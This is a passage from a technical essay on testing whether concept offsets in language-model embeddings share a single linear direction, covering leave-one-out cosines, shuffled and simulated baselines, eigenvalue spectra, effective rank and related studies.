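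*When Language Representations Interact* repeats the test on three newer models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. It covers male⇒female, two other non-linguistic concepts, and all 28 pairings of eight European languages. The word pairs are translations that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. The paper, which also shows only histograms, reports clean separation from random pairs for simple concepts such as male⇒female and partial separation for most language pairs. Separation is poorer for closely related or under-represented languages. For example, the Dutch–Swedish result is weak but still non-random.

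The 28 language results are also less independent than they look. If all the word lists covered the same meanings, the averages of the eight languages would determine all 28 directions. For example, English to French plus French to German would equal English to German. Only seven of the directions could then be independent.

Success on these concepts may not generalize to others. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) objects that Park and colleagues' 27 concepts, which are mostly inflections, noun attributes and translations, cover only a small part of the semantic space that matters for current models. It adds 23 sets of pairs, with each pair meant to differ in a single concept.

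### What random pairs can and can't show

The random pairs in these histograms are a weaker control than they look, because their mean and spread can be predicted without running the model. Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction. The difference between two words drawn independently therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 along any fixed direction, which is a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. This holds for the male/female direction, for the average of eleven nonsense offsets, and for a direction chosen at random. Random pairs that centre on zero are therefore no evidence that the direction means anything. Sampling 100,000 of them mainly shows how long the tails are.

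Measured against this standard deviation, weak alignment can also look strong. A typical whitened token vector in LLaMA-2 has a length of about √4,096 = 64, so the difference between two unrelated tokens has a length of about 90. A projection of 10 would be seven standard deviations above the random mean, but its cosine would be only 0.11. The horizontal axes in Park and colleagues' histograms are mostly labeled up to 10 or 20, which suggests cosines of at most 0.2 or so for offsets of typical length. True partners resemble each other, so their offsets may be shorter and the cosines higher. Still, a histogram far to the right of the random one can come from offsets nearly at right angles to each other.

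Skipping step 1 would invalidate the test. Eleven unrelated offsets of length 90 would each have a projection of about 27 onto their own mean, which is 19 standard deviations on the same scale.

Leaving out one pair does not help when its words appear in other pairs. In the earlier example of 21 unrelated things with three colours, removing ant/black leaves six other offsets that end in "black" in the average. If the whitened vectors were at right angles to each other, the leave-one-out cosine would be 0.34 and the projection about 31, even though only the list connects the things to their colours. In Park and colleagues' histograms, thing⇒color has the widest axis, with labels up to 40, possibly because colours repeat. If a list has to repeat words, step 1 should remove every pair that shares a word with pair i.

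### Why a class shift passes

A displacement between two groups of words is enough to pass the leave-one-out test, even if the pairing is wrong. Let T be the sum of all n offsets. The sum of the other offsets is then T − oᵢ, and adding up the dot products gives

```
Σ oᵢ·(T − oᵢ)  =  T·T − Σ oᵢ·oᵢ
               =  |T|² − Σ |oᵢ|²
```

The left side is positive when the offsets, on the whole, point the same way as the sum of the others. On the right side, T is n times the raw average offset, so re-pairing the words doesn't change it. If two groups of words have different averages, |T|² grows as n², while the sum of squared lengths grows only as n, so any two such groups will pass with enough pairs.

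The three invented countries and capitals have true offsets of (10, 1), (10, 1) and (10, −2), which give a sum of 900 − 306 = 594. The wrong matching has three offsets of (10, 0), which give 900 − 300 = 600. The mean leave-one-out cosine is 0.98 for the true pairs and 1 for the wrong ones.

The remedy is to rerun all four steps for each shuffled set of word pairs and compare the mean leave-one-out cosines. This is fast with raw offsets because shuffling doesn't change T.

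Since only the squared lengths of the offsets can change, the sum of products is higher for the true pairs exactly when true partners lie closer together than mismatched words. In a finite list, this can happen even with synonyms. A higher sum for the true pairs than for the shuffled pairs is therefore convincing evidence of a shared direction only if the leave-one-out cosines are also clearly above zero.

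### Supplying the missing score

Park and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can add numbers to the histograms. For each concept, a short report could contain:

- the number of pairs, and how many words occur in more than one
- the mean leave-one-out cosine and the concentration score
- the number of pairs with a negative projection, and which they are
- the mean leave-one-out cosine of the shuffled pairs, with a p-value

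The probability that a true pair has a higher projection than a random pair is a less informative measure, because it gets close to its maximum of 1 too early. If the projections of the true pairs are around 10 and those of random pairs have a standard deviation of 1.4, the probability is already very close to 1, and it would barely change if the true projections were 50.

The shortest lists have too few pairs for any score to be conclusive. The four pronoun pairs allow only eight distinct sets of sign flips, so a sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 0.125.

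### Holding out whole kinds of word

Leaving out father/mother is a weak test if dad/mom and grandfather/grandmother stay in the list. A stricter test is to group the pairs by kind, such as family members, royal titles and occupations, and estimate the direction without any pairs of the kind being tested.

The two versions can give very different results. Suppose there are 40 part–whole pairs, ten each from vehicles, mammals, buildings and plants, and the offsets are exactly parallel within each kind and at right angles between kinds. If one vehicle pair is left out, the sum of the remaining 39 offsets has a component of 9 along the vehicle direction and 10 along each of the other three. The leave-one-out cosine is therefore 9/√381 = 0.46, which would look like reasonable evidence for a single part–whole direction. Leaving out all ten vehicle pairs gives a cosine of 0. *The quasi-semantic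 competence of LLMs* found roughly this pattern for parts and wholes in LLaMA-2.

Grouping the male/female pairs by form is also useful. Actor/actress, host/hostess and waiter/waitress share an ending as well as a meaning, so a direction based on these words alone may be partly an "-ess" direction. Testing it on uncle/aunt would reveal that. With only 11 pairs, the groups will be small and the results noisy, but even a rough comparison between leaving out one pair and leaving out one kind is informative. If the cosine is barely lower when a whole kind is left out, the direction doesn't depend on a single kind of word.

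Holding out kinds of word rules out only shifts specific to one kind. A class shift remains possible, because a general displacement between male and female words carries over between kinds.

### Split halves

Split-half reliability, here the average cosine between directions estimated from random halves of the pairs, measures how reproducible the concept direction is. Under the signal-plus-noise model, a split-half cosine c also gives two other quantities:

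```
cosine of the full-list direction with the true one  =  √( 2c / (1 + c) )
shared fraction r, from   r / (1 − r)                =  2c / ( n (1 − c) )
```

For example, if ten pairs have a split-half cosine of 0.68, the direction estimated from all ten has an expected cosine of 0.90 with the true direction, and the shared fraction is 0.3. With 1,000 pairs, the same split-half cosine would mean a shared fraction of only 0.004. A split-half cosine therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the number of pairs.

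The largest study of this kind is *From Stories to Features*, by Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026). They used two language models to write 2,000 stories for each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as truthfulness and lying. Half of the stories express one pole and half the other, and each story has a counterpart that starts from the same setup. Scherbakov and colleagues computed a direction for each concept in six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters by taking the difference between the mean activations for the two poles at a given layer.

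With 8 stories per pole, two independent estimates of the same direction had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. The values for 8 stories imply a shared fraction between 0.07 and 0.10, from which the signal-plus-noise model predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, the same range as measured.

In those runs, the stories for the two poles came from independent samples. Scherbakov and colleagues also split the full set so that matched stories stayed together. Directions from separate quarters, with 250 stories per pole, then had a median cosine of 0.988 to 0.990, and directions from separate halves had a median of 0.994 to 0.995. These values imply a shared fraction of 0.25 to 0.28. Matching seems to have cancelled about three quarters of the noise, although other differences between the two sampling methods may have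 contributed.

Some concepts' directions converged faster than others, and the ranking was nearly the same in all the models compared. Truthfulness/lying, egoism/altruism and loyalty/betrayal were all among the slowest 5%. Convergence was slower when the two poles had more similar vocabulary, so some of the fastest concepts may have stable directions because certain words appear in one set of stories and not in the other. A small pilot can help in planning a large experiment, since how well a concept's direction classified stories after a pilot of 8 stories per pole had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well the direction reproduced in the full data.

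### Classifying held-out examples is easier than reproducing a direction

Researchers often test a direction by checking whether it separates new examples of the two poles. The usual score is the area under the curve, here the probability that a story from one pole projects further along the direction than a story from the other. Scherbakov and colleagues found that directions from just 8 stories per pole scored between 0.81 and 0.93 on new stories. But two such directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, which puts each roughly 50 degrees from the direction a very large sample would give.

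An estimated direction can be half wrong and still classify well because its error is spread over thousands of dimensions. The error adds some scatter to the projections of new stories, but it rarely favours one pole over the other.

The leave-group-out results show the same gap. Scherbakov and colleagues left out the stories in one language, of one genre, or by one of the two story-writing models, and estimated each direction from the rest. They used that direction to classify the held-out stories and compared it with the direction estimated from those stories alone. The table gives the range of medians across three models.

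| Held-out group | Area under the curve | Cosine with the group's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| One of five languages | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One of ten genres | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One of two story-writing models | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

Classification is almost perfect in every row, but the directions differ. Sampling noise can't explain the lowest cosines, because each of the two story-writing models contributed 500 stories per pole, and directions from two random halves of that size had a cosine of at least 0.994. A cosine of 0.87 is an angle of about 30 degrees, so part of each direction depends on which model wrote the stories.

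Changing the prompt around the same story had less effect. In Qwen3-8B, the mean cosine between directions from five prompt formats ranged from about 0.92 to 0.97. Braun's steering directions for Llama-2 varied much more between prompt formats, with cosines as low as 0.07. One likely reason for the difference is that Scherbakov and colleagues averaged only over the words of the story, which were identical in every format.

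There is a theoretical reason to expect some transfer between contexts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) models text as generated by hidden concepts. Under its assumptions, a language model's context vector is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of those concepts given the text. If the concepts are also independent given the text, changing one should move the context vector in much the same way whatever the others are. The approximation holds when the text almost completely determines the concepts, but short prompts often leave them uncertain.

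### Other domains

A still harder test estimates a direction in one domain and applies it in another. For temperature, one could estimate "warmer" from water words such as ice and steam and test it on Celsius values. Cowley and colleagues didn't run this test, but their mean cosines (0.16 within water words, 0.24 within Celsius values and 0.07 between the two) suggest the likely result. If the differences in each domain consisted of a common part plus noise, the average directions of the two domains would have a cosine of about 0.07/√(0.16 × 0.24) = 0.36. This is only a rough estimate, because many of the differences within each domain share a word, which distorts the first two figures.

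They found a similar pattern for three metaphors. One matched words for war with words for argument, such as attack with criticise and surrender with concede. The mean cosines between matching differences in the two halves of the metaphors ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. A direction learned from war words would therefore predict little about the differences between argument words, even though the words within each set are arranged similarly.

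A comparable test for gender would estimate the direction from pairs for people, such as king/queen and uncle/aunt, and apply it to pairs for animals, such as bull/cow and rooster/hen. Many of the animal words are rare and may not be single tokens, so the test might have to use context vectors.

### The parallelism score and cross-condition generalisation

Neuroscientists have developed two similar tests for brain recordings. The parallelism score is the mean cosine between difference vectors for the same variable in different conditions, so it is essentially the concentration score applied to averages of many recordings. Cross-condition generalisation trains a linear classifier to recognise the variable in some conditions and measures its accuracy in others.

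Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, applied the parallelism score to brain scans of people following combinations of three rules. Each combination had a logic rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule, which set the finger to press. There were four versions of each rule, giving 64 combinations. To compare two logic rules, they subtracted the brain activity for one from that for the other in combinations with the same sensory and motor rules. This gave 16 difference vectors for each comparison. They calculated the mean cosine between these vectors and compared it with the results from 1,000 random shuffles of the rule labels. In the brain regions with significant results, the average scores were 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logic rules and 0.29 for motor rules. As in word2vec, a score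 can be far above chance even when it would look like poor evidence of a single direction.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied both tests to eleven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models saw nonsense words such as "baf" and answered "left" or "right" to each. From time to time, all the correct answers switched without warning. In some sessions a model worked out the switch from a single error and then answered correctly for words it had not yet seen since the switch, while in the others it had to relearn the words separately. Zeng and Wang tested how consistently the models' internal vectors represented the context (which of the two sets of answers was correct) and the word shown.

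| Variable | Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Ordinary classification | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Context | Cross-condition generalisation | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Context | Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Word | Ordinary classification | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Word | Cross-condition generalisation | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Word | Parallelism score | 0.954 | 0.966 |

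The context rows support the same conclusion as the stories. A classifier trained on some words recognised the context for other words 85% of the time, even though the parallelism score was 0.495, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees between difference vectors. Cross-condition generalisation would have another limitation if applied to male and female words. The classifier learns to separate the two groups without using the pairing, so a class shift is enough for it to succeed.

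Zeng and Wang's general version of the parallelism score searches for the best pairing. It starts with eight conditions, four on each side of a distinction, and calculates the mean vector of each. There are 24 ways to match the four means on one side with the four on the other. The score for each matching is the mean cosine between the four resulting differences, and the final score is the highest of the 24. Searching makes sense when there is no natural pairing, as long as the chance baseline includes the same search. For their baseline, Zeng and Wang shuffle the coordinates of the vectors separately in each condition, then repeat the search.

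Such a search would be a mistake for counterfactual pairs, where the correct pairing is known in advance. In the example with France, China and Canada, it would pick the wrong capitals, because the offsets to those capitals are perfectly parallel. Comparison with the baseline would not reveal the error either. Shuffling the coordinates in each condition destroys the displacement between the two groups as well as the pairing, so that displacement alone could beat the baseline.

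Parallelism scores are also hard to compare with cosines between word offsets, because averaging over repeated trials removes noise before the cosine is computed. Zeng and Wang sampled 15 trials per condition by default. If single differences had a shared fraction of 0.1 and the rest were independent noise, averaging 15 of them in each condition would raise the expected cosine to 0.63.

### Predicting the whole vector

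The most literal form of held-out prediction is to reconstruct a missing vector. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe each item by a list of attributes and assume that its vector is the sum of one vector per attribute. They leave out one item, estimate the attribute vectors from the other items by least squares, and add up the missing item's attribute vectors to predict its vector. For example, the vector for "weightily" should be close to the sum of the vectors for "weight", "-y" and "-ly". They repeat the procedure 100 times with the attributes randomly reassigned to items.

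For sentences, the attributes were 47 concepts such as location or theatre name, which occurred in 90 combinations. The missing item was the average vector of all sentences with the same combination. Guo and colleagues report the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors, and how often the right item was among the five nearest to the prediction.

| Vectors | Cosine, true attributes | Cosine, shuffled attributes | In the nearest five, true | In the nearest five, shuffled |
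|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

Llama has the highest cosine but the smallest advantage over shuffled attributes. Its sentence vectors all point in similar directions, so even a prediction from the wrong attributes comes close. In the most extreme case, an untrained BERT model, the cosine was 0.9884 with the true attributes and 0.9882 with shuffled ones, so an almost perfect prediction contained practically no information about the attributes. In word2vec, the cosine for 278 words with several suffixes was only 0.44, but this was higher than in any shuffled run.

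The retrieval scores also need an untrained baseline. The untrained BERT model placed the right item among the nearest five 44% of the time, the same as after a million training steps. Sentences about the same things share many words, and even an untrained network gives similar inputs somewhat similar vectors. Successful retrieval therefore doesn't show that training produced an additive structure.

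For counterfactual pairs, the additive version predicts the vector for "queen" as the vector for "king" plus the average offset of the other pairs. The cosine between this prediction and the real "queen" would again be misleading, because "king" alone is already close to "queen". A better baseline is to predict no change at all. The useful measure is then how much the average offset reduces the squared error compared with that baseline. For offsets of length 1 and a concentration score s, the reduction averages

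1 − (1 − s) × n/(n − 1).

With a score s of 0.3, the average offset removes 23% of the squared error for 11 pairs and 29% for 63. It reduces the error only if s is greater than 1/n, where n is the number of pairs, so 11 pairs need a score above 0.09 for the average offset to help predict a new pair. The four invented family and hero pairs have a score of 0.147, below the threshold of 0.25 for four pairs. Using the average of three of these offsets to predict the fourth makes the squared error 14% larger than applying no offset.

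## Telling one direction from several

The offsets in a word list can show moderate average alignment and predict held-out pairs even when they follow two unrelated directions. Suppose a male/female list has 40 offsets of length 1, half from family words and half from occupations. Any two offsets from the same group have a cosine of 0.4, and any two from different groups have a cosine of 0. Each offset then has a cosine of 0.4 with 19 others and 0 with the remaining 20, so the mean cosine is 7.6/39 = 0.195.

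The two groups have common directions a and b. A family offset has a component of √0.4 = 0.63 along a and none along b. The overall direction lies 45 degrees from each, so the offset's cosine with it is 0.63 × 0.71 = 0.45. A single direction with a shared fraction of 0.2 gives the same cosine, √0.2 = 0.45.

| Measure | Two groups, two directions | One direction, shared fraction 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
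| Mean cosine between offsets | 0.195 | 0.20 |
| Cosine with the true overall direction | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mean leave-one-out cosine | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Histogram of the 780 cosines | 380 near 0.4 and 400 near 0 | All near 0.2 |
| Eigenvalues | 8.6, 8.6, then 0.6 | 8.8, then 0.8 |

As in the earlier part–whole example, the held-out cosine would fall to 0 only if we left out a whole group, which requires guessing the groups correctly.

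The spread of the offsets' cosines with their average can also miss the problem. Braun reasonably treats a wide spread as a sign that activation differences point in different directions, but here all 40 offsets have the same cosine with the average, so there is no spread. If the groups had 30 and 10 pairs, the cosines would be about 0.6 and 0.2, and the two groups would be visible in the spread.

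### Eigenvalues and a procedure

The first principal component of a set of offsets is the unit vector with the largest sum of squared dot products with them, and that sum is its eigenvalue. The second has the largest sum among unit vectors perpendicular to the first, and so on. For offsets of length 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of offsets. They are also the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines between offsets, so computing them for 40 pairs takes only a 40 × 40 matrix, even in 4,096 dimensions.

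```
m offsets with cosine c to each other and 0 to all others:
   one eigenvalue of        1 + (m − 1)c
   m − 1 eigenvalues of     1 − c

two groups     (m = 20, c = 0.4):   8.6 twice, 0.6 38 times
one direction  (m = 40, c = 0.2):   8.8 once,  0.8 39 times
```

Offsets can vary along a second direction without forming separate groups. If they also differ by degrees in formality, for example, the histogram may have one broad peak instead of two, but the second eigenvalue would still be large.

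To look for further directions:

1. Sort the pairs by kind of word and inspect the cosine matrix for blocks of high values. Choose the kinds before looking at the cosines.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the unit offsets twice, with and without subtracting their mean.
3. Compare them with eigenvalues from a baseline that contains only one shared direction.
4. Compute the effective rank, and the same quantity for the baseline.
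5. Remove the common direction from every offset and test whether what is left of some pairs predicts what is left of others.

### Subtracting the mean changes the question

Without subtracting the mean, a single large eigenvalue suggests that the offsets lie along one line. After subtracting the mean, a large eigenvalue shows that the offsets also differ from their average in a systematic way. In the example, the two-group case still has one eigenvalue of 8.6 after the subtraction, for the direction that separates family words from occupations. The single-direction case loses its large eigenvalue and has only eigenvalues of 0.8 left.

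A spectrum with one large value followed by small ones therefore supports the one-direction claim before the mean is subtracted but counts against it afterward. Raw offsets that lie exactly on one ray but differ in length are an exception, because subtracting the mean leaves them on the same line. Standard software for principal components usually subtracts the mean automatically.

Recent papers differ on whether to subtract the mean from the differences before analyzing them. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracts it from the activation differences between a fine-tuned model and its base model, then builds a steering vector from the leading components. If every difference were the same vector plus noise, subtracting the mean would remove the shared vector before the analysis began. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) keep the mean in *Disentangling Steering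 Vectors* because they want to rebuild each difference in full from a small set of directions.

Principal component analysis without mean subtraction can show that the offsets lie along one line, but not that they point the same way along it. The method squares the dot products, which removes their signs, so reversing any of the offsets leaves every eigenvalue unchanged. For example, ten offsets of equal length on one line, five in each direction, have a single nonzero eigenvalue but a mean of zero. The researcher must therefore check the signs of the projections separately.

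### The gender direction of 2016

The best-known analysis of this kind is *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016). They computed the principal components of the normalised offsets between 300-dimensional word2vec vectors for ten gender pairs, including she/he, woman/man and Mary/John. The first component explained most of the variance. For comparison, they averaged the eigenvalues from 1,000 draws of ten random unit vectors, and these fell off gradually. They called the first component the gender direction and used it to measure and remove gender stereotypes.

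The written procedure of Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracts each pair's midpoint from its two words, rather than subtracting the average offset from all the offsets. Each pair contributes two half-offsets with opposite signs, so the result is the same as keeping the mean, and it doesn't depend on the order of the words. Another experiment provided evidence about order. Crowdworkers listed words that are female or male by definition, and the researchers classified each word by which word in a pair it was closer to. Across the ten pairs, 75% to 93% of the classifications were correct, so the pairs largely agreed on which side is female.

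The analysis did not show that the offsets were parallel, and Bolukbasi and colleagues say they are not. They attribute this to pairs having different biases, words having several meanings, and word counts being noisy. For N unit offsets, the leading component's share of the variance is at least 1/N + (N − 1)/N × the concentration score, so with ten pairs, a share of 50% means the score is at most 0.44. The pairs also differed in what they captured. Mary/John correctly classified 75% of the definitional words and 87% of a second list of stereotypes, while the figures for female/male were 84% and 75%.

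Random unit vectors are also a weak baseline. With ten of them in 300 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is at most about 14% of the total. But three of the ten gender pairs were forms of the same pronouns (she/he, her/his and herself/himself). If those three offsets were identical and the other seven were unrelated to them and to each other, the first component would explain 30%. Bolukbasi and colleagues allowed that gender might need more than one dimension, and wrote their algorithms to work with several.

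### A baseline for each eigenvalue

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, repeated the gender analysis with a better baseline, the same words paired at random. They trained word2vec on 20 random resamples of a set of New York Times articles. Only the true pairs had a single dominant component, so that result depended on how the words were paired. For pairs about social class, such as richest/poorest, shuffling raised the first component's share of the variance. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, reproduced the general pattern but also found that shuffled pairs did better for some lists.

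A large first eigenvalue does not show which concept the direction represents. In the New York Times vectors, the words closest to one end of the gender component included "herself", "her" and "pregnant". Those closest to the other end included "his" and "himself", but also "pitching", "baseball" and "Syndergaard", a pitcher's surname. The articles came from April to June 2016, during the baseball season.

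Class shifts also affect the spectrum. Antoniak and Mimno built lists from a random noun and its four nearest neighbours, and paired each list with another. The first component explained more variance when the two lists were less similar (a correlation of −0.67 with similarity), even though the pairs were not meaningful.

Re-pairing is a good baseline for the first eigenvalue but a poor one for the second. In the toy space of man, woman, king and queen, the wrong pairs have offsets (3, 2) and (−3, 2). Their squared components sum to 18 along the royalty axis and 8 along the gender axis, so the first component is royalty and the second is gender. Van der Togt and colleagues saw something similar in real vectors, where the second component of the shuffled gender pairs was close to words such as "her", but the second component of the true pairs was not. Because shuffling adds this kind of variation,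 a real second direction can have a smaller eigenvalue than the second component of the shuffled pairs.

A fairer test for the second eigenvalue compares it with those from simulated offsets that share only one direction. To build each simulated set, one takes the offsets of random word pairs from the vocabulary, removes their component along the concept direction, rescales the remainders to match those of the true offsets, and adds back the estimated common part. A thousand such sets show how large the second eigenvalue gets when the offsets share nothing else. Random sign flips don't work for this test because they leave the eigenvalues unchanged when the mean is not subtracted.

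### Effective rank does not count shared directions

The effective rank condenses a spectrum into one number. Divide each eigenvalue by their total to get shares pᵢ. The Shannon effective rank is then

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

which is 1 if a single direction holds all the variance and k if k directions hold equal amounts. Another common measure is the smallest number of components that together hold 90% of the variance.

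| Measure | Two groups, two directions | One direction, shared fraction 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon effective rank | 21 | 30 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 34 | 35 |
| Eigenvalues well above the noise | 2 | 1 |

The set with two shared directions has a lower effective rank than the set with one. Both ranks are high because most of each offset is noise, and the single direction leaves more noise than the two directions do. Effective rank therefore measures how widely the offsets spread, and must be compared with the simulated baseline before it can be used as evidence about shared structure.

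Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, gave three Qwen and Llama models pairs of opposing instructions for seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour. Each trait had 100 pairs, from five instruction pairs and twenty questions. They fitted conceptors, which are soft filters that keep the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and measured in two ways how widely the filters' strength was spread over directions. By both measures, the strength was spread more widely for the paired differences than for the activations with the trait present, in all 21 combinations of model and trait.

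That result doesn't count against a single shared direction, because Razdan and Balamurugan's covariance formula removes the mean difference before measuring the spread. They note that a leading mean direction can coexist with broad variation around it. Subtracting two activations also combines their independent noise.

### Do the leftovers predict each other?

Unlike noise, a shared second direction should reappear in new pairs. In the two-group example, removing the overall direction from a family offset leaves a component along a − b, and removing it from an occupation offset leaves one along b − a. The cosine between two leftovers is about 0.25 if they come from the same group and about −0.25 if they come from different groups. The mean cosine is again close to zero, so averaging would hide the pattern.

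We can test for several directions without guessing the groups. We leave out one pair, estimate the common direction from the rest, and remove that direction from every offset, including the held-out one. We then compute the first principal component of the other 39 leftovers and measure the share of the held-out leftover's squared length that lies along it. In the example, this share is about 23%. It would be a small fraction of 1% if there were only one direction and the noise were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. We use squared length because half of the leftovers point the opposite way, and squaring ignores the sign.

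As before, pairs that share words or are near-duplicates must be left out together, or a peculiarity shared by two pairs will look like a second gender direction.

### Groups, cones, circles and scatter

Two large eigenvalues can come from several different arrangements. Leaving noise aside, the mean and the cosine matrix help to tell them apart:

| Arrangement | Mean offset | Large eigenvalues with the mean kept / removed | Cosine matrix |
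|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | Long | 1 / 0 | Uniformly high |
| Two groups at right angles | Moderate | 2 / 1 | Two blocks |
| Cone in a plane | Long | 2 / 1 | Positive, varying gradually |
| Full circle | Zero | 2 / 2 | Positive and negative, in a regular pattern |
| Unstructured scatter | Near zero | 0 / 0 | Near zero |

A cone contains every weighted sum of a few directions with no negative weights. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies this idea to truthfulness, using directions at right angles to each other that should all strengthen the same behaviour. For word pairs, the offsets would fan out but never oppose each other. If unit offsets fill a quarter circle evenly, their mean has a length of 0.90 and the two eigenvalues hold 82% and 18% of the variance. An average direction would work reasonably well for all of them. Even if the offsets lie inside a cone, an experiment on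 the model's behaviour is needed to show that every direction in the cone has the same effect.

If the points lie on an open curve, the offsets between neighbouring points change direction gradually, so the cosine matrix has high values near the diagonal and lower values farther from it. The temperature words from ice to steam may lie on such a curve.

Lee and colleagues list stranger shapes in their survey, including spirals for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA-3 8B, and for the periodic table in LLaMA-3 70B. The most thoroughly studied counterexample is the circle formed by the days of the week.

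### The days of the week

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports tests of language models on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Combining seven days with seven durations gave 49 prompts, and a version with months had 144. At many layers, the vectors for the day or month formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components. GPT-2 also had such circles, although it could hardly answer the questions.

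The offsets from each day of the week to the next sum to zero, like those between the four seasons, so they cannot all share a direction. The same is true of a cycle through any seven unrelated words. In both cases, if the seven offsets have equal length, their mean cosine is exactly −1/6, so that value is not evidence that the days form a circle. The eigenvalues are more informative, because the offsets around a regular circle have all their variance in two components, while those around a cycle of seven unrelated vectors of equal length have 54% in the first two.

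Seven points can also form a circle without the positions between them meaning anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for inputs whose vectors fall between those of the days in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days moved the vector towards the centre of the circle instead of towards the other day.

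Their last experiment comes close to a test of counterfactual pairs. They took tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced the day with each of the other six. In the plane of the circle, the scatter among vectors for the same day was 0.65 of the circle's radius. Subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven versions reduced it to 0.23. The surrounding text therefore mostly shifts all seven days together. Going from Monday to Tuesday produces roughly the same displacement in any text, even though "the next day" has no single direction across the week.

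Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. There are only seven weekdays, so a continuous quantity such as colour could behave differently.

### How many directions do real concepts need?

Whether pair differences appear to share one direction or several depends heavily on the method. Hiramatsu and colleagues split mean differences, such as the one between unsafe and safe responses, using a small sparse autoencoder that rebuilds each activation difference as a sum of directions with non-negative weights. They tested two datasets, two models and two depths, and obtained several interpretable directions instead of one. The difference between unsafe and safe responses contained components related to refusing, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

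This is good evidence that an average direction can combine several effects. It is weaker evidence about the number of directions, because the autoencoder is designed to return several and language-model judges then select the interpretable ones. Hiramatsu and colleagues also matched each unsafe activation with its nearest safe one, so their pairs are not counterfactual. They sometimes used the same safe activation repeatedly, which creates the shared-vector problem described earlier.

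In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimated 20 directions for five models from some product-review domains, depression symptoms or political topics. They then measured how much those directions covered of the squared length of a held-out group's mean difference. At middle layers, coverage was 43% to 96% for sentiment, 30% to 92% for depression and 30% to 74% for political stance. At the final layer, the 20 directions covered 14.5 to 56.2 percentage points more than the single mean-difference line.

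A single average misses much of what new groups share with the old ones. Some of the gain comes from having more directions, but directions from sentences expressing sentiment or political leaning still beat the same number of directions from neutral sentences on the same topics. The low coverage for political stance suggests that being for or against something is represented quite differently from topic to topic.

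Coverage also depends on which mean the researchers subtract. In Gemma-2-2B, 20 directions fitted to positive reviews alone covered 52% of the held-out sentiment difference when the researchers subtracted the positive reviews' own mean, and 78% when they subtracted a mean shared with the negative reviews.

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect for concepts with many values, such as animals and countries. It compared ten methods on six concepts and four models by moving the models' activations to points sampled from each estimated representation. Subspaces with their own starting point worked better than single directions or subspaces through zero. Most of this advantage came from the starting point rather than the choice of directions. A multi-dimensional method should therefore be compared with a single direction that has the same starting point.

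Counting how many directions must be removed before a concept becomes undetectable also doesn't show whether there is one direction or several, because the count depends on the removal method. Razdan and Balamurugan tested two methods and averaged the results over three models and seven traits. Before removal, a linear classifier identified the trait with 89% accuracy on held-out questions. LEACE, which uses whitening to choose what to remove, lowered this to 66% by removing one direction. INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the direction it uses, lowered it to 83% after one direction and needed 20 directions to reach 67%.

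LEACE's success in removing a concept by erasing one direction is little evidence that the offsets share a direction. A linear classifier can separate two groups better than chance only if their means differ, and erasing one direction is always enough to make two means equal, however scattered the offsets are.

The directions may not be unique. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) estimated gender subspaces from BERT's vectors for short biographies. The subspaces from LEACE and from an ordinary linear classifier both retained as much information about gender as the full vectors. Almost no gender information remained outside the LEACE subspace, but a lot remained outside the classifier's. Finding one direction that reveals gender therefore does not rule out others.

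### Why ten pairs are too few

Ten offsets give at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, or nine after subtracting the mean, even in 4,096 dimensions. Their effective rank therefore cannot exceed 10, and ten unrelated offsets come close to that limit. With only ten pairs, effective rank cannot distinguish a concept that needs 10 directions from one that needs 1,000.

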